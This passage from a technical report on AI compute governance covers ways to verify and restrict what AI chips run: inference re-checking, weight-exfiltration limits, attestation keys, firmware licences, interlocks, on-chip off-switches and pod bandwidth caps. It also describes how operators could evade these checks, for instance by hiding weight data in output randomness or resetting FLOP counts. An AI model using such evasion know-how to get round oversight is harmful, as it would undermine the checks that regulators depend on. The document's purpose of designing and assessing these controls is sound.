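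Where exact matching isn't practical, the method in *DiFR* tolerates some variation. Many runtimes add a random number to each possible token's score and pick the highest total. If the verifier uses the same starting value, or seed, for the random numbers, it should nearly always pick the same token. More than 98% matched in the experiments. For the others, the method measures how far the operator's token fell below the verifier's choice:

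difference = highest total − total of the operator's token

The verifier averages this over many tokens. The experiments used three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Detecting that the KV cache was stored at lower precision usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, when the two sides used different GPUs, the standard average failed to detect a small change in how randomly the runtime picks tokens.

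Any remaining freedom in the answers could also carry hidden data out of the building. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that a similar check reduced this hidden data to less than 0.5% of the possible amount for a model with 30 billion weights, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day could then leak less than five gigabytes a day, so leaking a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days. The check is a strong defence for a large model but almost none for a small one, since a 23-megabyte adapter would take about seven minutes at five gigabytes a day.

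Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace re-running. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its private data. But according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), producing such a proof takes several orders of magnitude longer than the computation, partly because the proof must account for every intermediate value. *DiFR* cites an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, after 23 days of preparation. A proof would also cover only the declared computation, so it would not rule out other work on the chip before or after it.

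### Who holds the keys

Certificates and attestation reports are only as trustworthy as AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, whose root keys could certify a forged report. Monfared and colleagues also note that researchers have broken commercial trusted execution environments, and an operator has the physical access that would help it do the same.

One reply is to make the hardware open to inspection. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, projects that publish designs for security chips, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. But an inspector also has to know that the factory followed the published design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a finished chip and comparing its layout with the design, though they list doing this reliably as an open problem. They also suggest putting servers in tamper-proof enclosures, which still need to be developed.

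The parties could also divide control of the keys. Gloria Z suggests involving several parties, so that no single company's signature is enough. For example, a verifier might require one signature from the GPU and another from a monitoring device made in a different country. Forging a report would then take both keys. This helps only if the monitoring device independently observes the GPU, because a device that merely signs whatever the GPU reports will sign false reports too. Another option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's key from tiny accidental differences in its manufacture, so the manufacturer doesn't have to create a secret key and put it on the chip.

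Meters and re-runs on the verifier's own computers do not rely on the chip makers' keys, but they have wider margins. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several independent layers of verification. A dishonest operator would then need a false account that agrees with the certificates, power readings, memory tests and re-runs all at once. That is hard to keep up through a large training run lasting months, but much easier for a 22-minute job.

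## Whether general-purpose GPUs can be locked this way

A lock would have to stop unapproved work before it starts, unlike meters, certificates and re-runs, which catch it later. Some component between the operator and the GPU's arithmetic circuits would therefore have to check each job and block unapproved ones. That component could be the driver, the GPU's firmware, a separate monitoring chip, a device on the data path into the GPU, or part of the GPU's own circuitry.

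### Where a job could be blocked

The driver is the easiest place to add a check. Kernels and addresses pass through it on their way to the GPU, and anyone with enough programmers can write the check without the chip maker's help. Petrie and Aarne mention that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to build a credible record of how a model was trained. But a TEE proves only which software ran. The operator can still start the server with different software, so Petrie and Aarne conclude that such checks can verify how a chip was used but can't enforce a rule.

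Firmware is harder to replace because the GPU accepts only versions signed by the chip maker. It may also be well placed to monitor what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small management processors, and those that communicate with the driver can access the whole chip, including its memory controllers. Firmware could still be too slow, since a checker in the earlier inference example had only 33 microseconds for each launch.

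New firmware could also make the chip stop unless it regularly received a signed operating licence from its maker or a regulator. The issuer could withhold renewal until auditors had seen evidence that the operator was following the rules. Each licence could specify the oldest acceptable firmware version, which would force the operator to install later updates. Somebody could bring the licence on a drive, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

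For chips already in use, however, the operator has to agree to the first firmware update. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, acknowledges that chip makers don't typically design the features that protect firmware to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware.

The guarantee processor, flexHEG's separate monitor, would be a small chip with a published design. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units in a Blackwell GPU. It could plug into a spare slot in the server and read the GPU's memory, but the data would pass through other components, where a sophisticated operator might falsify it. NVIDIA's confidential mode also currently blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory, so NVIDIA would have to change this before a scheme could use both a TEE and a plug-in monitor.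 A device that can only read memory can report an unapproved job but cannot stop it.

An interlock could stop the job because data and instructions pass through it to reach the accelerator. It also doesn't depend on the accelerator's internal workings being trustworthy. The nearer it is to the arithmetic circuits, the more of the computation it can monitor and the faster it has to be. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second on the route to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the GPU's capacity, respectively.

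They favour putting the interlock in the network card, which is relatively easy to replace. Amazon already fits its own cards in NVIDIA's server racks. An interlock there could refuse to connect thousands of GPUs for a forbidden training run. But a network card carries traffic between servers, while kernels normally reach the GPU from the CPU in the same server. The 22-minute fine-tuning job on eight GPUs would send nothing through the card, so to catch it the card would also have to read the GPUs' memory.

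Baker and colleagues find the same difficulty with devices that copy traffic for later analysis. To copy everything a GPU receives, engineers would have to modify proprietary connections, some inside the chip's package. Devices farther from the GPU are easier to install but capture less of the traffic, and each would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds at 100 gigabytes per second.

Circuits inside the GPU could see the most and would be the hardest to remove. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Each one performs some essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps its own allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the circuit receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops working.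 An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use this share of an H100's 80 billion:

(10,000 × 40,000) / (80 × 10^9) = 0.5%

This design controls how much a chip computes, but a licensed chip would run any kernel. The authority could refuse to renew the licence of an operator who breaks the rules, but only after the violation. In one calculation, Petrie assumes two licences a day, and an operator could complete the fine-tuning job 32 times on one 12-hour licence.

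### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They also cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which suggests that an older generation of chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. Adding the two gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the chip makers start work. If they started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between mid-2030 and late 2034. Even then, the old chips would be uncompetitive only for the largest models, and could still be used to fine-tune smaller ones.

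Add-on hardware could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne think an outside research effort costing $10 million to $100 million could have it in use within two to four years, if it is easy to integrate with existing servers. Otherwise, everyone would have to wait for the chip designers.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of each mechanism as high, medium or low. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. In the table, the times for driver software and firmware come from Scher and Thiergart, and the rest come from Petrie and Aarne.

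| Where the check runs | What it can see | Who must cooperate | Existing chips it reaches | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver software in a TEE | Kernels and addresses sent through that driver | Operator | Those with a confidential mode | 1–4 years for a secure TEE |
| Signed firmware | Potentially the whole GPU | Chip maker, and the operator for the first update | Those that can take the update | 1–3 years for licences, 2–5 for limits on functions |
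| Plug-in guarantee processor | GPU memory, if the GPU allows it | Operator, and probably the chip maker | Most, if a suitable slot is free | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Interlock in the network card | Traffic between servers | Operator and the maker of the card | Most, with a new card | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Circuits inside the GPU | Potentially everything | Chip maker | None | 3.7–7.9 years |

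Scher and Thiergart rate all their mechanisms in this table as medium, but they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. But Baker and colleagues count only $4.1 million in research grants for flexHEG in 2024, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

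The technology is still at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power and doesn't check programs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would record traffic for later checks but would not monitor individual GPUs.

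### What the optimists are promising

The CNAS report argues that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already have much of what on-chip governance needs, citing the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps as an example. It argues that "moderate development effort" would fill most of the gaps. The main exception is protection against physical tampering, which the report estimates leading firms could achieve in 18 months to four years.

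Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, see such hardware as a way to spread AI widely without losing control of it. They compare it to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove a car's mileage. They don't expect companies to develop the hardware in time on their own, so they propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype that industry could take over.

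Baker and colleagues, who are more guarded, can outline a plausible answer to every problem they identify, but they expect the technical methods "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on a long list of research problems. Petrie and Aarne, who are otherwise hopeful, believe a state could probably defeat even the best tamper-resistant enclosures available. Scher and Thiergart think limits on a chip's functions could be very difficult to make robust on existing hardware.

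These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the optimists mostly have simpler rules in mind. Ammann and Dalrymple's examples include proving where a chip is, how much computing went into a model, and whether the model passed a test. CNAS concentrates on licences and on proving claims about a training run. A chip can count operations or check a licence without determining what the program does. A lock that permits only approved computation has to distinguish approved programs from all others, and more secure hardware doesn't make that easier.

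### Why generality is the obstacle

The GPUs that run language models are also used to forecast weather, render film scenes and screen possible drugs. They run new kinds of AI model too, including some designed after the authority wrote its rules. All this work relies heavily on the same basic arithmetic. Apple can require a signature on every iPhone app because the developer finishes the app before anyone installs it, but AI engineers write and compile new kernels all day and soon discard many of them.

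Baker and colleagues list several ways to handle non-AI work in an AI data centre. The operator could move it to CPUs or other chips not specialised for AI. It could also do the same task with a neural network, such as one that predicts the result of a simulation, so that the checks designed for AI would apply.

If the work stays as it is, the verifier could rerun part of it. For a physics simulation, the operator would save the state at regular intervals, and the verifier would recompute the steps between one randomly chosen save and the next. For drug screening, the verifier would recheck a random sample of the candidates. The verifier could also classify a job as non-AI from its code, the way it moves data, or the layout of the cluster. If the work isn't sensitive, the operator can show it to the verifier.

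Re-running a job works for a scheme that collects evidence, but a lock has to decide before the job starts. The remaining options are moving the work elsewhere, which may make it much slower, or examining the code in advance, which means waiting for approval. A verifier also has fewer ways to catch a false declaration about non-AI work. For example, it can test whether a model has memorised the data it supposedly saw last in training, but there is no similar test for an airflow simulation.

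### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

An authority could list the functions that a chip may perform or those that it may not. With a permitted list, the authority would supply the GPU code for each approved model and type of server. Scher and Thiergart rate this proposal as medium and expect it to take 2 to 5 years. They rate a forbidden list as low and estimate 2 to 15 years, but add that "This may be impossible."

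Scher and Thiergart's example of a forbidden function is backpropagation, the method that calculates gradients in training. As the earlier single-layer training example showed, its main steps are ordinary matrix multiplications, which approved models also need. Scher and Thiergart think blocking backpropagation would probably require the authority to replace AI software with approved libraries and stop developers from writing code outside them. But restricting a chip to approved libraries already gives it a list of permitted software, instead of only a list of forbidden functions.

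Mistakes in a permitted list are usually easier to catch than mistakes in a forbidden list, because they tend to block honest work and a customer will complain the same day. If a mistake in a forbidden list lets a forbidden program run, the operator has no reason to report it.

The authority has to keep a permitted list up to date. If the list covers 50 models on four types of server, and each combination gets one software update a month, the authority has to approve 2,400 releases a year. A well-staffed agency could manage that for GPUs that only serve models, but not for research, where the code changes every day. An authority could therefore lock the GPUs used for serving and leave the research GPUs programmable. It would then have to rely on compute accounting and inspections for the research GPUs, where someone would most likely train a forbidden model.

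### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has already tried to restrict one use of its GPUs. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Ethereum was usually the most profitable currency to mine, and mining it meant computing a particular kind of hash repeatedly. That February, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a driver that checked for signs of this calculation and, if it found them, cut the calculation's speed by about half. Games and other programs ran normally.

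According to NVIDIA, the driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another so that owners couldn't remove the limit on mining speed. In May 2021, the company extended the limit to new versions of several other cards. It didn't limit cards it had already sold, and it offered miners a separate line of products. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022, about 15 months after the launch. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

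This was an unusually easy case for a forbidden list because the list had essentially one entry, a published algorithm with a distinctive pattern of memory use that games don't share. The chip maker also designed the limit and controlled the driver, firmware and chip. An unapproved language model is much harder to single out because it uses the same arithmetic as an approved one.

In other respects, a treaty would have advantages that NVIDIA lacked. Its cards were in private homes, where nobody could inspect them, and they didn't need a licence that expired. Removing a limit unnoticed would be harder in a data centre with inspectors, cameras and regular licence renewals. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against locks on chips that nobody inspects than against locks in general.

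### Chips built for one model

Using less general chips is one way to avoid the problem of generality. Scher and Thiergart give Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Etched's Sohu as examples of chips specialised for inference. They rate inference-only chips as medium, needing one to four years, but warn that many specialised chips could be adapted for training without much effort, as one engineer has shown with Inferentia. Even a chip that couldn't train models would still run any unapproved model that someone loaded onto it.

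A chip with the weights built into its circuits goes much further. Gloria Z considered this possible only in theory, but Taalas, a company in Toronto, announced one in February 2026 that contains Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights. Taalas reports that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest alternatives, while costing a twentieth as much to build and using a tenth of the power. A GPU spends much of its time fetching the weights from separate memory for every token, and most of the gain comes from avoiding this.

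Nobody can replace the weights in such a chip after an authority has checked them, and the operator can't supply different kernels. Inspectors might also be able to confirm which model a chip contains by taking apart a random sample of chips and scanning their layers, as Baker and colleagues suggest for checking other hardware.

Taalas left room for adapters on its chip so that customers could customise the model. An operator could use them just as on a GPU. An authority would have to require a version of the chip that either doesn't support adapters or accepts only signed ones.

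The chip is also much less flexible. A new model needs a new chip, which Taalas says it can produce in about two months. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in the model, the owner can filter its inputs and outputs but can't retrain it. Taalas also stored many of the weights at only three bits each, which made the answers somewhat worse. At eight billion weights, the model is small by current standards, so a frontier model would have to be spread across many chips.

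The industry would still need programmable chips to train the next model. Hard-wired chips would help most if they replaced GPUs in ordinary services, so that inspectors had fewer GPUs to watch. Adding them to a data centre that keeps all its GPUs would not limit what the data centre can compute.

### Limits that ignore the code

The alternative is to leave GPUs programmable and limit the total computing behind any result, regardless of the program. Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could do this. Each interlock counts its own accelerator's operations. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches a list of the counts for every accelerator that contributed to that data.

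The list has to keep each accelerator's count separate. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If they kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With a million accelerators, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

An operator might try to restart the FLOP count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as new data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore either require an explanation for large transfers of incoming data or delay them. If the system stopped every job at 10^26 FLOP and delayed incoming data by three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP through successive jobs would take at least 30 months.

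Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler limit, on the connections between groups of GPUs. They would arrange GPUs in pods of 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to the outside. This takes advantage of the fact that text takes up far less space than the gradients that pods have to exchange when they train a model together. Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and took 6.2 seconds per training step. They compare the traffic that a pod needs in each direction for training with the traffic it needs to receive text for inference:

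training: (405 × 10^9 weights × 2 bytes) / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

inference: 40,000 tokens per second × 17 bits ≈ 85 kilobytes per second

Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, but newer methods close much of this gap. In DiLoCo, for example, each group of chips trains by itself for many steps before sharing its results. Other methods compress the gradients. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could share results a hundred times less often and send a hundredth as much data each time. Training would then need 13.1 megabytes per second, about 150 times as much as inference. They suggest a limit of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second, which is enough for text but would make this kind of training roughly a hundred times slower.

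Inspectors could check the limit by looking at cables and switches and installing cameras, without seeing any code or weights. A metal screen around each pod would block hidden radio links. Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle to this and expect it to take one to two years.

The limit also burdens honest users. Services that produce images or video, and simulations that span several pods, might need more bandwidth than it allows. Loading the Llama model through the slow connection would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening a fast one occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to watch the fast connection closely. At 400 gigabits per second, it could send a full set of gradients in only 16 seconds, so pods could use it to combine two days of separate training. This might not work well, because two days of training is about 28,000 steps,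 far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite.

The figures also date from 2024, and low-communication training has developed since then. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites a newer version of DiLoCo from 2026. Scher and Thiergart warn that the limit would be much less effective if most of the computing in training went into generating data, because generating data is inference, which the pods could do separately. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way.

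The limit has no effect inside a pod, which can run any model that fits in its memory, approved or not, and train at full speed. The table shows how long one pod of H100s at 40% utilisation would take to do the jobs discussed earlier.

| Job or limit | Pod of 128 | Pod of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 82 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's approval threshold | 2.3 days | 18 days |
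| 10^23 FLOP, its ceiling for existing models | 23 days | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP, its ceiling for new models | 7.5 months | 5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6 years | 50 years |

Pods of 128 GPUs would seriously hinder a run of 10^25 FLOP, but one pod could reach the draft treaty's ceiling for new models in under eight months without any outside connection. Pods of 16 would enforce that ceiling much better. Scher and Thiergart also mention pods of four, which would make the largest models very slow to run. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, doesn't fit in the memory of even eight H100s at 16 bits per weight. But four H100s can hold a model with 70 billion weights, and could train an adapter for it on 10 million tokens in about 44 minutes.
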